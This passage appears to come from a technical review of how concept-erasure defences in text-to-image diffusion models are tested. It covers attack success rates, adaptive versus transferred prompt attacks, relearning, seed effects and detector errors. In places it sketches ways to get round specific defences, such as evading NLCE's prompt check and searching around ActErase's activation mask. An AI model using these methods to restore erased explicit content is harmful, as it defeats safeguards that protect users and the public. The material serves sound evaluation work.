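| Test | Unedited model | MACE | AdvUnlearn | TRuST, influence | TRuST, sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I2P | 17.9% | 2.3% | 26% | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 83.5% | 7.6% | 16.0% | 0.83% | 0.93% |
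| MMA-Diffusion | 96.8% | 37.7% | 27.3% | 6.2% | 7.7% |
| P4D | 98.9% | 14.6% | 20.0% | 0.27% | 0.46% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 79.7% | 17.6% | 21.1% | 1.18% | 1.75% |

(AdvUnlearn's 26% on I2P is probably an error, since it is higher than the unedited model's rate.)

TRuST has the lowest rates in every row, and it barely affects other pictures. The influence version changed FID by only 0.016. On P4D, TRuST leads the strongest earlier method, SalUn, by about one percentage point, since SalUn scored 1.3% in the same comparison. Mansi and colleagues state this lead as 14.33 points, which is the gap to MACE. SalUn did much more damage to other pictures, though, raising FID by 27.31.

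### Whether the adaptive tests were adaptive

Mansi and colleagues call P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk adaptive because both attacks search on the erased model. That makes them white-box attacks, but not adaptive ones in Tramèr and colleagues' sense. Both date from 2023, and Mansi and colleagues describe no changes to them for TRuST. The adaptive adversary knows the erasure procedure, but neither attack uses that knowledge, since their objectives don't involve concept neurons or either of TRuST's penalties.

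The results also fail one of the 2019 checks, which is that a white-box attack should do better than a transferred one. MMA-Diffusion's transferred prompts succeeded 6.2% of the time against the influence version, five times as often as UnlearnDiffAtk and 23 times as often as P4D. Different starting prompts could explain some of this, since MMA-Diffusion also beats UnlearnDiffAtk on the unedited model. But they don't explain the gap to P4D well, because P4D does about as well as MMA-Diffusion on the unedited model.

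The same thing happened in a smaller test on SDXL-Turbo, a newer image model. With the influence version, unoptimised I2P prompts produced nudity 3.12% of the time, compared with 0.57% for P4D, which had full access to the weights.

An attacker who has the weights can also reuse prompts from other attacks, so under TRuST's threat model the adaptive adversary succeeds at least 6.2% of the time, the rate for MMA-Diffusion's prompts. The 0.27% and 1.18% figures are success rates for two particular searches. A simple next step would be to start P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk from MMA-Diffusion's prompts and measure how far they improve on 6.2%.

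### A test tailored to TRuST

An attack designed for the sensitivity version would begin by checking whether the defence has weakened the gradients that prompt searches use. The loss penalises gradients with respect to the weights, whereas P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk need gradients with respect to the prompt, but in a cross-attention layer the two are linked. The layer multiplies a token's vector $c$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get $k = Wc$. If $g$ is the gradient of the model's output with respect to $k$, then

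$$\frac{\partial}{\partial W} = g\,c^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial c} = W^\top g$$

TRuST does not change the text encoder, so $c$ stays the same for the concept's name. Training can shrink the gradient on the left only by shrinking $g$, which is also a factor in the gradient on the right. The penalty could therefore weaken the signal a prompt search gets near the concept's name, even if some other prompt still produces the concept.

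This hypothesis is untested, and there are reasons to doubt it. A small gradient may mean that the name no longer affects the model's output, which is the goal of erasure. A search that follows only the gradient's direction doesn't need a large gradient. The influence version, which has no such penalty, has even lower attack success rates, so weakened gradients can't fully explain TRuST's results.

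Several existing tools could test whether uninformative gradients explain TRuST's low rates. Evaluators could measure the prompt gradient before and after erasure, both at the concept's name and at random prompts, and plot the attack's loss along random directions, as Tramèr and colleagues did for k-Winners-Take-All. They could also run RECORD, which computes the actual loss for its best candidate tokens, or start from embeddings far from the concept's name, where the penalty was not applied during training. If the gradients appear informative and these searches also fail, TRuST's low rates would be much more convincing.

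The influence version may have a different weakness, because its threshold is relative and a weight counts only if it stands out from the others. Suppose 100 weights have an influence of 1 on the score and three have an influence of 10. The threshold is then about 4.3, and TRuST selects the three. If training evened out the influence so that all 103 weights had about 1.26, the total would be the same but TRuST would select none. Mansi and colleagues report that the number of concept neurons drops sharply during training. That drop could mean that the concept is gone or that it has spread across more weights. Recounting with the original threshold would help distinguish the two.

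The formula for the influence penalty is also an incomplete guide for an attacker. It uses a count, which changes in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent would need a smooth substitute. An adaptive attacker should therefore work from the code, which Mansi and colleagues have released.

### Recovery after release

Unlike most developers of concept-erasure methods, Mansi and colleagues also tested attackers who change the released model, though they treat this as an extra check outside their main threat model.

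One test ran the model at lower numerical precision, which in language models can bring back unlearned material. It made little difference. For the influence version, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 4.92% of the time at 32-bit precision, and 3.90% and 4.41% in two 16-bit formats. The 32-bit figure is about four times the 1.18% in the main results for what should be the same test, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. 8-bit and 4-bit formats, which people use to fit large models onto graphics cards with limited memory, would be a harder test.

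The other test was a relearning attack, in which Mansi and colleagues trained an erased model for 30 steps on 349 real explicit images with automatically written captions. On I2P prompts, the share of outputs that a detector flagged rose from 0.274% to 0.379%. They conclude that recovery is negligible "under such a bounded retraining protocol", which the evidence supports.

However, the 30-step limit is low. The sensitivity version of TRuST needs twice as many steps to erase a concept, and the influence version needs more than three times as many. Nobody tested another erasure method against the same 30-step attack, so it is unclear whether TRuST resisted the attack or the attack was too short to restore nudity in any erased model. In experiments by Suriyakumar and colleagues, celebrities that MACE had erased began to return within 20 steps, but those experiments used different concepts and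 images.

The retrained model was also tested only on I2P prompts. A little training might not bring nudity back for ordinary prompts but could still make optimised prompts more effective. Running P4D or UnlearnDiffAtk again after the 30 steps of retraining would have tested this.

### Four other papers from 2026

Four more papers show how common TRuST's choice of tests is, though the five together are only a sample. The entries for AEGIS and NLCE cover the main text of each paper.

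*AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the denoiser against adversarial prompts and also optimises the target that replaces the concept. *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) overwrites some of the denoiser's internal activations while it runs. *Forget-It-All* (Deng, Hui and colleagues, 2026) removes the connections that respond most to the unwanted concepts, without training. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) presents NLCE, which tries to erase one dog breed or flower without harming similar ones.

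| Eraser | Base models | Attacks run | Attack designed for this defence | Embeddings, non-text inputs or retraining | Wording of the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRuST | Stable Diffusion 1.5; fewer tests on 2.1 and SDXL-Turbo | Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion, P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk | None | Retraining for 30 steps | "robust unlearning under both adversary types" |
| AEGIS | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 | Ring-A-Bell, P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk | None | None | "markedly reduces attack success rates" |
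| ActErase | Stable Diffusion 1.5; no attacks on SDXL and 3 | Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion, P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk | None | None | "strong robustness against adversarial attacks" |
| Forget-It-All | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5; no attacks on SDXL | Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion, UnlearnDiffAtk | None | None | "the best robustness across all three benchmarks" |
| NLCE | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None | None | None | "irreversible removal" |

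None of the five tested a learned word, although BARRIER's developers did so the same year, alongside optimised and transferred prompts.

Of the erasers in the table, NLCE has the fewest tests and is described in the strongest terms. Its last stage sets parts of the model's internal activations to zero wherever traces of the concept remain. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues write that this guarantees the elimination of any remaining activations and prevents recovery. But in their own results on ordinary prompts, after they had erased ten dog breeds at once, a classifier still recognised the erased breed in 26.8% of pictures. They also acknowledge that NLCE may leave some nudity in difficult cases at balanced settings.

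An adaptive attacker could also exploit how NLCE chooses its edits. When there are several concepts to erase, NLCE checks the prompt for each one, by its words and by embedding similarity, and applies only the matching edits. The attacker would search for a prompt or learned word that produces a concept without triggering the check, so that the model runs with no edit for that concept.

Deng, Hui and colleagues give the clearest example of the gap between transferred and white-box attacks. In their comparison, Forget-It-All scored 87.9 against Ring-A-Bell and 96.8 against MMA-Diffusion, both transferred attacks, where higher scores are better. If these are percentages of prompts that failed, the attacks succeeded about 12% and 3% of the time. UnlearnDiffAtk, a white-box attack, succeeded 61.7% of the time. Publishing that figure is good practice, and it was the lowest rate among the six methods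 compared. But none of the other five used adversarial training, and AdvUnlearn, which does, had reached about 21% two years earlier.

The scores for the transferred attacks also need checking. Forget-It-All and TRuST both report a score of 87.3 for ESD under MMA-Diffusion, but in TRuST it is the percentage of prompts that succeeded, and in Forget-It-All it is apparently the percentage that failed.

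### AEGIS and its weaker results

AEGIS is the most informative of the four on robustness, partly because Li and colleagues report where it did worse. They first asked why erasing the word "nudity" leaves much of the concept intact. In an ESD model, the noise predictions for "nudity" and "naked" moved well away from the original model's, but those for "sexual" and "erotic" moved much less. They suspected that the usual training target was a poor choice, because one word may lie far from the centre of a concept's meaning.

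AEGIS therefore learns an embedding closer to that centre and trains the model away from it. For nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 8.45% of the time against AEGIS, compared with 52.11% when Li and colleagues left out the learned embedding.

On version 2.1, the rate was 26.76%, and P4D reached 35.92%. Li and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that version 2.1's different text encoder and training data make concepts more entangled and so harder to isolate. Many papers would have reported only version 1.4, leaving readers no reason to expect a threefold difference between versions.

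The three attacks also disagree more than usual on AEGIS. Each cell below gives the rate on version 1.4, then on version 2.1:

| Concept | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nudity | 12.06% / 35.92% | 8.45% / 26.76% | 3.52% / 12.68% |
| Van Gogh's style | 36% / 40% | 12% / 28% | 10% / 22% |
| Church | 28% / 34% | 6% / 16% | 8% / 24% |

With version 1.4, P4D beats UnlearnDiffAtk by 24 points on Van Gogh's style and 22 on churches, although the two attacks performed about equally on the erased models that Zhang and colleagues tested. AEGIS also trains against P4D's loss, but it updates its adversarial prompt by only one small step in each round of training. P4D's longer search may therefore find low-loss prompts that the model didn't learn to resist. For churches, transferred prompts did better than UnlearnDiffAtk on both versions, which is another failure of the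 2019 check. Testing with UnlearnDiffAtk alone would have given a rate of 6% for churches.

The comparison with AdvUnlearn makes AEGIS look better than it should, because Li and colleagues compare only methods that edit the denoiser. They therefore use AdvUnlearn's weaker denoiser version, which has UnlearnDiffAtk attack success rates of 64.79% for nudity, 38% for Van Gogh's style and 58% for churches. The version that Zhang and colleagues recommend trains the text encoder, and its rates were 21.13%, 2% and 6%. Compared with that version, AEGIS does better on nudity, the same on churches and worse on Van Gogh's style. There is a case for leaving the text-encoder version out, since anyone with the weights can swap the original encoder back in. But AEGIS's headline results are for prompt attacks, where it isn't clearly ahead of that version.

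### White-box attacks reused as fixed prompts

Readers can't tell from an attack's name in a results table which model the attacker searched on. P4D, for example, produces a list of prompts. If the evaluator runs the search separately on each erased model, the test is white-box. If the evaluator runs it once, or downloads someone else's list, and gives the same prompts to every model, the attack is still called P4D, but it is now a transferred attack that tests each new model for weaknesses found in another.

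ActErase may have been tested only with prompts that weren't optimized against it. Sun and colleagues used 1,000 published MMA-Diffusion prompts and three published sets of Ring-A-Bell prompts, and they don't say that they reran P4D or UnlearnDiffAtk on ActErase. They also describe both attacks differently from the papers that introduced them, saying that P4D uses a language model to expand a set of starting prompts and that UnlearnDiffAtk follows the gradient of a safety classifier.

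Sun and colleagues report that UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 27.18% of the time for nudity on ESD, an older method, while the papers on TRuST, AEGIS and Forget-It-All report rates between 73% and 76%. A fixed list of prompts would explain the low figure. Different scoring might also explain it, since Sun and colleagues count the images that show nudity after erasure as a share of those that showed it before.

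The distinction matters for ActErase because of how it works. Sun and colleagues run the model on harmless prompts and store its average activations $x_{\text{avg}}$. They then replace part of the activations $x_t$ that a new prompt produces:

$$x_p = M \odot x_{\text{avg}} + (1-M)\odot x_t$$

The mask $M$ is 1 for the entries that respond to the concept and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Suppose P4D finds a prompt on the unedited model that produces nudity mostly through entries where $M$ is 1. ActErase overwrites those entries, so the prompt fails. A search on the model with the replacement in place would get no gradient from the overwritten entries, so it would look for a prompt that produces nudity through the other entries. Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking the whole defence, which requires this second search.

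Sun and colleagues report attack success rates against ActErase of 0.06% for P4D and 0.00% for UnlearnDiffAtk. The average over seven sets of prompts is 0.60%, the lowest of the methods they compared. The 0.06% is probably a misprint, because most of the other P4D figures match whole numbers out of 103 images, where a single success would be about 1%. If 0.06 is a proportion, the rate is 6% and the average rises to about 1.4%, which would put ActErase third, behind the erasers TRCE at 1.25% and STEREO at 1.27%.

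If the P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk prompts were fixed, even a true zero would show only that ActErase blocks prompts found on other models. Forget-It-All, which also acts on the denoiser's feed-forward layers, resisted most transferred prompts but failed on 61.7% of the prompts that UnlearnDiffAtk optimised. Running the same search through ActErase's replacement step would show whether it has a similar weakness.

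## Why the same erased model gets different attack success rates

Five papers report how often UnlearnDiffAtk makes an ESD model generate nudity again, with rates from 19.2% to 76.35%. The highest rate comes from *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026), a study of random starting noise. The other four papers introduced AdvUnlearn, TRuST, BARRIER and the RECORD attack.

| Source | Base model | Unedited model | ESD | AdvUnlearn |
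| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues (AdvUnlearn) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 73.24% | 21.13% |
| Mansi and colleagues (TRuST) | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 79.7% | 76.1% | 21.1% |
| Komaei Koma and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | – | 76.35% | – |
| Miksa and colleagues (BARRIER) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 90.27% | 43.15% | 3.40% |
| Beerens and colleagues (RECORD) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | – | 19.2% | 14.2% |

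AdvUnlearn's advantage over ESD varies just as much. The attack success rate against AdvUnlearn is 8% of the rate against ESD in the BARRIER paper, 29% in the AdvUnlearn paper and 74% in the RECORD paper.

### Tracing the differences

Some of the variation is due to chance. Most of Zhang and colleagues' percentages for nudity match whole numbers out of 142 prompts, so 73.24% is probably 104 successes. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 65% to 80%, which includes 76.1% and 76.35% but not 43.15% or 19.2%.

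The gap between 73.24% and 19.2% is the most informative, because Beerens and colleagues attacked erased models that Zhang and colleagues had released. If Zhang and colleagues tested those same models, the entire 54-point gap comes from differences between the tests. Zhang and colleagues let the attack add a few tokens to prompts taken from I2P, while Beerens and colleagues made it build prompts almost from scratch. Beerens and colleagues also generated ten images for each prompt and counted successful images instead of successful prompts.

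The two groups also used different detectors. Zhang and colleagues used NudeNet, which labels covered and exposed body parts. Beerens and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1 as a classifier, which picks the description that gives the smallest error in predicting noise. For nudity, the options were four descriptions and an empty one. This method has no threshold and always picks an option, so a strange picture can be classified as nudity because the other options fit even worse.

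Stable Diffusion 2.1 is also an unusual choice of nudity detector, since it builds on version 2.0 and its filtered training data. It still detected nudity in 87.6% of the unedited model's images. Because the prompts, the counting method and the detector all differ between the two papers, comparing their results can't show how much each change contributed to the difference in attack success rates.

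Even papers that use NudeNet may count different things. Mansi and colleagues flag a picture if NudeNet finds anything other than covered body parts, faces, bare feet or bare bellies. That rule would count a shirtless man, because NudeNet has a class for exposed male chests. On I2P, Miksa and colleagues set NudeNet's confidence threshold at 0.6. A lower threshold or a longer list of classes would raise every model's score.

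Two papers can also report similar attack success rates for the same erased model when erasure had very different effects in their tests. The rate for ESD is about the same in the AdvUnlearn and TRuST papers, but the rate for the unedited model is 100% in AdvUnlearn and 79.7% in TRuST. ESD therefore lowers the attack's success rate by about 27 points in the first test and by less than four in the second.

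The TRuST paper's 21.1% attack success rate for AdvUnlearn may be copied from earlier work rather than newly measured. Mansi and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5, for which Zhang and colleagues had measured 16.20%, but their figure matches the earlier result for version 1.4. If so, the match doesn't confirm the earlier result.

The figures from Miksa and colleagues are harder to trace. They followed the setup from the STEREO paper, which used 95 prompts for nudity. ESD's 43.15% is 41 of 95, but AdvUnlearn's 3.40% doesn't match any whole number of prompts, since three would be 3.16% and four 4.21%. The 3.40% figure must come from a different count or contain an error.

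They also don't specify whether the ESD model in their attack results is ESD-x or ESD-u. Miksa and colleagues report 315 detections for ESD-x and 123 for ESD-u on I2P with the same detector, so the version could matter a great deal.

### When an attack does worse than no attack

An attacker who can change a prompt can also leave it alone. A competent attack should therefore never score below the plain prompt, for the same reason that a white-box attack on a classifier shouldn't do worse than a transferred one. Beerens and colleagues' results often fail this check. One of their models used SPM, an eraser that adds a small adapter to the denoiser, to erase churches:

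| Test of SPM with churches erased | Images classified as churches |
| --- | --- |
| No attack | 84.6% |
| P4D | 51.6% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 22.8% |
| RECORD | 92.2% |

The plain prompt was a request for a photorealistic image of a church, and SPM had barely suppressed the concept. P4D discarded this prompt and started from random tokens. UnlearnDiffAtk kept the prompt in the first few positions and filled the rest with an even mixture of the whole vocabulary, so dozens of poorly chosen tokens could outweigh the few that worked.

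Both attacks also optimise the model's noise predictions rather than the classifier's output, and a prompt can improve the predictions without improving the classifier result. Comparing the final prompt with the plain prompt would have exposed the problem.

Simply asking the SPM-erased model for churches produces them 84.6% of the time, so the 22.8% attack success rate reflects a failed search and is almost no evidence of how robust SPM is.

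This case is extreme but not isolated. Beerens and colleagues tested 30 combinations of eraser and concept. UnlearnDiffAtk scored below the plain prompt in 16 of them, P4D in nine and RECORD in three. Some of these gaps are only one image in 500, but the gaps for nudity are large. ESD's score fell from 49.2% with no attack to 19.2% under UnlearnDiffAtk, and AdvUnlearn's fell from 38.4% to 14.2%. The lowest ESD figure in the five-paper comparison and the 14.2% beside it for AdvUnlearn are therefore poor guides to how well these erasers resist attack.

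Komaei Koma and colleagues report similar reversals. With ordinary prompts, nudity appeared in 28.6% of images from EAP and 12.3% of images from ACE, an eraser that also trains the model's empty-prompt predictions. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, the rates were lower, at 21.74% and 2.81%. The attack tests may have used different prompts or a different detector, which would explain the drop but also mean the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

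### Scoring the best attack on each item

Including the plain prompt among the attacks, and counting an item as broken if any of them succeeds, removes this problem. It also captures the fact that different attacks succeed on different items. For $n$ items and a set of attacks $A$, the combined score is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a\in A}\, s_{i,a}$$

where $s_{i,a}$ is 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on item $i$ and 0 if it fails. AutoAttack scores image classifiers in the same way.

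Suppose two attacks are tested on ten items. Attack A succeeds on items 1 to 4 (40%), and attack B succeeds on items 3 to 7 (50%). An attacker who tries both succeeds on items 1 to 7 (70%). Reporting only the stronger attack would miss items 1 and 2, and averaging the two rates would give 45%, which is less than B achieves alone.

The combined success rate of several attacks, meaning the share of prompts on which at least one succeeds, lies between the highest separate rate and the sum of the rates. Zhang and colleagues ran five attacks on AdvUnlearn for nudity, with success rates of 39.44% for concept inversion, 21.13% for UnlearnDiffAtk, 19.72% for P4D, and 5.63% and 3.52% for two other text searches. If all five used the same prompts, the combined rate is between 39.44% and 89.44%. An attacker who can only type can't use concept inversion, which lowers the range to between 21.13% and 50%.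 Results for each prompt would give the exact rates.

The formula works only when the attacks share the same items. In the RECORD experiments, each attack built its own prompts, so their results can't be matched item by item, and the best available summary is the highest attack success rate for each model. The combined score also rises as evaluators add attacks, so scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same attacks with the same number of tries.

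### Seeds and repeated tries

A user who doesn't get the picture they want can ask again with another seed. If each image independently has probability $p$ of showing the concept, the probability of at least one success in $n$ images is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt independently has a $p = 5\%$ chance of success, the chance that at least one of $n = 20$ attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A paper could truthfully report either 5% or 64% as the attack success rate for the same model.

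Whether successes are counted by image or by prompt affects the comparison between Beerens and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues. UnlearnDiffAtk's 19.2% on ESD in the RECORD paper is a share of images, with ten images per prompt. If every prompt had the same chance of success, 88% of prompts would have produced nudity at least once. If the successes were concentrated on a few prompts, that share could be as low as 20%. How much of the gap to Zhang and colleagues' 73.24% this explains depends on how many images they allowed the attack for each prompt.

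Komaei Koma and colleagues tested the effect of seeds without any attack. For each of 200 nudity prompts from Six-CD, a benchmark for concept removal, they generated one image with the benchmark's fixed seed and 20 more with random seeds. An image counted as a failure if Open-NSFW2, another nudity detector, scored it above 0.5. The last column gives the share of random-seed images that failed, counting only prompts that passed with the fixed seed.

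| Eraser | One seed, 200 images | 20 seeds, 4,000 images | Other seeds, prompts that had passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESD | 14.0% | 12.8% | 7% |
| UCE | 35.5% | 33.5% | 25% |
| MACE | 30.5% | 30.9% | 22% |
| Receler | 19.5% | 17.3% | 12% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 76.0% | 81.1% | 55% |
| SalUn | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1% |

Komaei Koma and colleagues call this "probabilistic forgetting" and warn that testing with one seed creates an illusion of safety. Their figures for ESD support a narrower conclusion, that one seed couldn't identify which prompts were safe. It still estimated the average failure rate well, giving 28 failures in 200 images, compared with 510 in 4,000 for 20 seeds.

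The ESD figures also show that erasure failures are concentrated in certain prompts. With the fixed seed, 172 prompts passed, but 7% of their images with other seeds failed, which is about 240 failures. If these are among the 510, the other 28 prompts account for roughly 270 failures in 560 images. Prompts that failed with the fixed seed therefore failed about half the time with other seeds, compared with 7% of the time for prompts that passed.

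The formula for repeated tries overstates the risk when it uses an average over such different prompts. For ESD's average of 12.75%, it predicts that 93% of prompts would fail at least once in 20 images. Applying it to the two groups separately lowers this to about 80%, and differences within each group would lower it further. Counting the prompts that failed at least once would avoid assuming that they all have the same failure rate.

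ESD draws its starting noise at random during training, so many of its updates use noise that wouldn't have produced nudity. At each step, Komaei Koma and colleagues generate pictures from 20 starting noises, score them with a classifier, and train only on the four highest-scoring ones. This reduced ESD's failures from 510 to 201 and UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 76.35% to 23.28%. They acknowledge that rarer starting noises may still bring the concept back.

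### What zero successes can show

When they added this sampling method to ACE, Komaei Koma and colleagues recorded a success rate of 0.00% for Ring-A-Bell over 4,000 images. A result of zero sets an upper limit on the true rate, but doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of no successes in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

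$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an attack fails on all 142 prompts, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is about 2.1%. An attack that works on one prompt in 50 could therefore have failed on all 142.

When an attack never succeeds in a test, its true success rate could still be above zero, and a smaller test leaves a higher upper bound on that rate. One of the text searches that Zhang and colleagues ran on AdvUnlearn never recovered parachutes or tench, but they had only 50 prompts for each object, so the 95% upper confidence bound for each is 5.8%. Ring-A-Bell's 0.00% on AdvUnlearn in the BARRIER paper came from 95 prompts, which gives a bound of 3.1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent tests with no successes.

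The 4,000 images from ACE are not independent, because they come from 200 prompts with 20 seeds each. The formula gives less than 0.1% for 4,000 tests and about 1.5% for 200. The 1.5% figure is safer to quote because success depends heavily on the prompt.

These bounds also apply only to the attack that had zero successes and to prompts like the ones tested. If UnlearnDiffAtk failed on all 142 prompts, RECORD or a learned word might still succeed often, and so might UnlearnDiffAtk from starting prompts unlike those 142.

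### Detector errors in both directions

A detector can miss the concept or report it where it is absent. If it catches a share $s$ of the images that show the concept and wrongly flags a share $f$ of those that don't, then a true rate of $p$ appears as

$$p_{\text{observed}} = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

If a detector catches 90% of the images that contain the concept and wrongly flags 3% of the rest, a true attack success rate of 2% appears as 4.7%, and most of the apparent successes are false. With the same detector, a model that never produces the concept still scores 3%. If a detector never gives a false alarm but catches only half of the images that contain the concept, a true rate of 24% appears as 12%.

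Repeated tries make it more likely that a prompt triggers at least one false alarm. With a false alarm rate of 1% per image and 20 images for each prompt, about 18% of prompts would seem to succeed on a model that never draws the concept. Scoring the best of several attacks has the same effect.

Data from Komaei Koma and colleagues allow a rare comparison between two detectors and human annotators. Five annotators labelled 2,000 images per model, generated from 100 of the prompts with 20 seeds each. The detectors scored all 4,000 images, so small differences may come from the choice of prompts. "Adaptive" marks models trained with the new sampling method.

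| Model | NudeNet | Open-NSFW2 | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 67.5% | 85.2% | 90.0% |
| UCE | 17.2% | 33.5% | 49.7% |
| ESD | 5.3% | 12.8% | 24.0% |
| ESD, adaptive | 2.3% | 5.0% | 2.8% |
| EAP, adaptive | 6.9% | 16.0% | 18.6% |
| Receler, adaptive | 2.6% | 8.2% | 21.8% |

In images from ordinary ESD, people found nudity almost twice as often as Open-NSFW2 and more than four times as often as NudeNet. Both detectors' rates were much closer to people's on the unedited model, at least in relative terms. A detector that works well on ordinary pictures may therefore miss much of the nudity an erased model produces, perhaps because it is partial or distorted.

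The errors can also change which eraser looks better. Open-NSFW2 flagged nudity half as often in adaptive Receler's images as in adaptive EAP's, but people found it slightly more often in Receler's. For adaptive ESD, people reported less nudity than Open-NSFW2 did, which suggests that some of the detector's flags were false alarms.

In Komaei Koma and colleagues' tests, both the human and automated evaluations found less nudity with the new method for all four erasers they tried it on. They write that the human results closely match the automated ones, but the rates don't, and neither does the ranking of adaptive EAP and Receler.

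NudeNet's scores for the adaptive models need extra caution because NudeNet was also used to select those models' training images. A model can learn to avoid images that NudeNet flags without learning to avoid nudity. Komaei Koma and colleagues used Open-NSFW2 for their main results for this reason, but a second detector may miss some of the same nudity.

Human checks are most useful where detector errors would change the conclusion. If an attack succeeds only a few times, a person can check every success for false alarms. The images that the detector did not flag are too numerous to check in full, so people would label a random sample of them to look for misses. Evaluators should sample each erased model separately, because error rates measured on the unedited model may not apply to it.

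Human labels are imperfect too, since annotators may disagree about what counts as nudity. Komaei Koma and colleagues don't report how often theirs did. Labeling also exposes annotators to explicit images, so the researchers warned them beforehand and obtained their consent.

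## What an attack suite must include before removal is claimed

Published evaluations of erased models have gone wrong for at least five different reasons, and no single stronger attack would have caught them all.

| Case | What the evaluation missed | What exposed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ESD, UCE and other weight edits of 2023 | Input space: most test prompts named the concept | A learned word |
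| Negative Prompt and SLD | Objective: plain concept inversion ignored the defence | An objective that included the defence |
| AdvUnlearn, churches | Search strength: P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk overlooked prompts that worked | RECORD, with P4D's loss and the same access |
| EraseDiff, celebrities | Access assumption: nobody would change the weights | Fine-tuning on other people's portraits |
| SPM, churches | Measurement: two attacks scored below the plain prompt | The plain prompt, run as a baseline |

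These failures are evidence against different claims. RECORD's results count against the claim that AdvUnlearn withstands adversarial prompts. The EraseDiff model generated the celebrities again only after retraining, so that result doesn't show whether typed prompts could recover them from the original release. We don't yet know whether TRuST's low rates are real, because Mansi and colleagues tested it only with existing attacks.

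A defence can also fix one weakness and keep another, so the ranking of erasers changes with the attack. Meng, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Dark Miner*, ran five attacks on eight defences against nudity. SLD had the second-lowest rate under concept inversion, at 32.2%, but UnlearnDiffAtk beat it every time. Ablating Concepts was nearly the reverse, with 100% under concept inversion and 37% under P4D. (SLD's 32.2% may be too low if the attack again ignored the defence.)

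Rankings of erasure methods can change even without a new attack. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) reports that ConceptPrune was the most robust of the methods it compared on nudity, ahead of ESD. Tae and colleagues prompted six erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 without attacking them, and the ConceptPrune version produced explicit nudity most often, while the ESD version did so least often.

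### Four claims and the tests each one needs

*Generative Model Unlearning* (2025), a survey, links common metrics to the claims they can support. The table below proposes tests for each type of claim about concept erasure. Each claim also needs all the tests in the rows above it, because an attacker who has the weights can also attack through prompts.

| Claim | What people can do | Tests to add |
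| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary use: the model suppresses the concept for normal prompts | Type what they want to see | Direct prompts, paraphrases, synonyms, subtypes and translations, with many seeds; damage to other concepts |
| Outside attackers: the model resists people without access to it | Type adversarial prompts and look at the pictures | Transferred prompts from several attacks; a search that only queries the model |
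| Fixed weights: the model resists people who have the weights but change only inputs | Compute gradients; supply word vectors, embeddings, noise or partial pictures | Token search with at least two optimisers; embedding inversion with the defence in the objective; non-text inputs; one attack designed for the defence |
| Removal: the weights no longer hold the concept | Retrain the model or replace its parts | Relearning and harmless fine-tuning, compared with a model that never learned the concept |

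Claims of suppression or resistance should include an attack success rate and a number of tries, such as "fewer than 5% of prompts within 20 images". A later evaluator can then check that figure, and a few successful attacks do not refute the claim.

A single genuine attack success refutes a claim of removal. Passing every test supports only the weaker claim that these tests detected no surviving knowledge of the concept.

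### Paraphrases, synonyms and translations

Three benchmarks show how much a short list of direct prompts can miss. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (HUB; Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested seven erasers on 33 concepts. It used a language model to write about 10,000 varied prompts for each concept and translated 1,000 of them into each of five European languages. The table gives the share of pictures in which a detector found the erased material, averaged over nudity, violence and disturbing content.

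| Model | I2P prompts | HUB prompts in English | HUB prompts translated | Ring-A-Bell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, unedited | 33.9% | 64.7% | 32.2% | 79.6% |
| ESD | 18.9% | 34.3% | 15.9% | 47.6% |
| UCE | 35.6% | 60.3% | 24.8% | 78.0% |
| MACE | 27.4% | 34.4% | 35.4% | 36.0% |
| Receler | 17.3% | 27.2% | 8.5% | 38.9% |

ESD's rate nearly doubles from I2P to HUB's English prompts, and UCE has almost no effect on the latter. MACE nearly halves the unedited model's rate in English, but on translated prompts it produces the material slightly more often than the unedited model does. This is easy to overlook because MACE's rate on translated prompts, 35.4%, is close to its English rate. The unedited model's rate halves in translation, presumably because Stable Diffusion understands other languages less well, so evaluators should always compare an erased model with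 the unedited one on the same translated prompts.

Translating the prompts also weakened one of the best results. With Ablating Concepts, celebrities still appeared in 2.2% of pictures from English prompts and 12.8% of pictures from translated ones.

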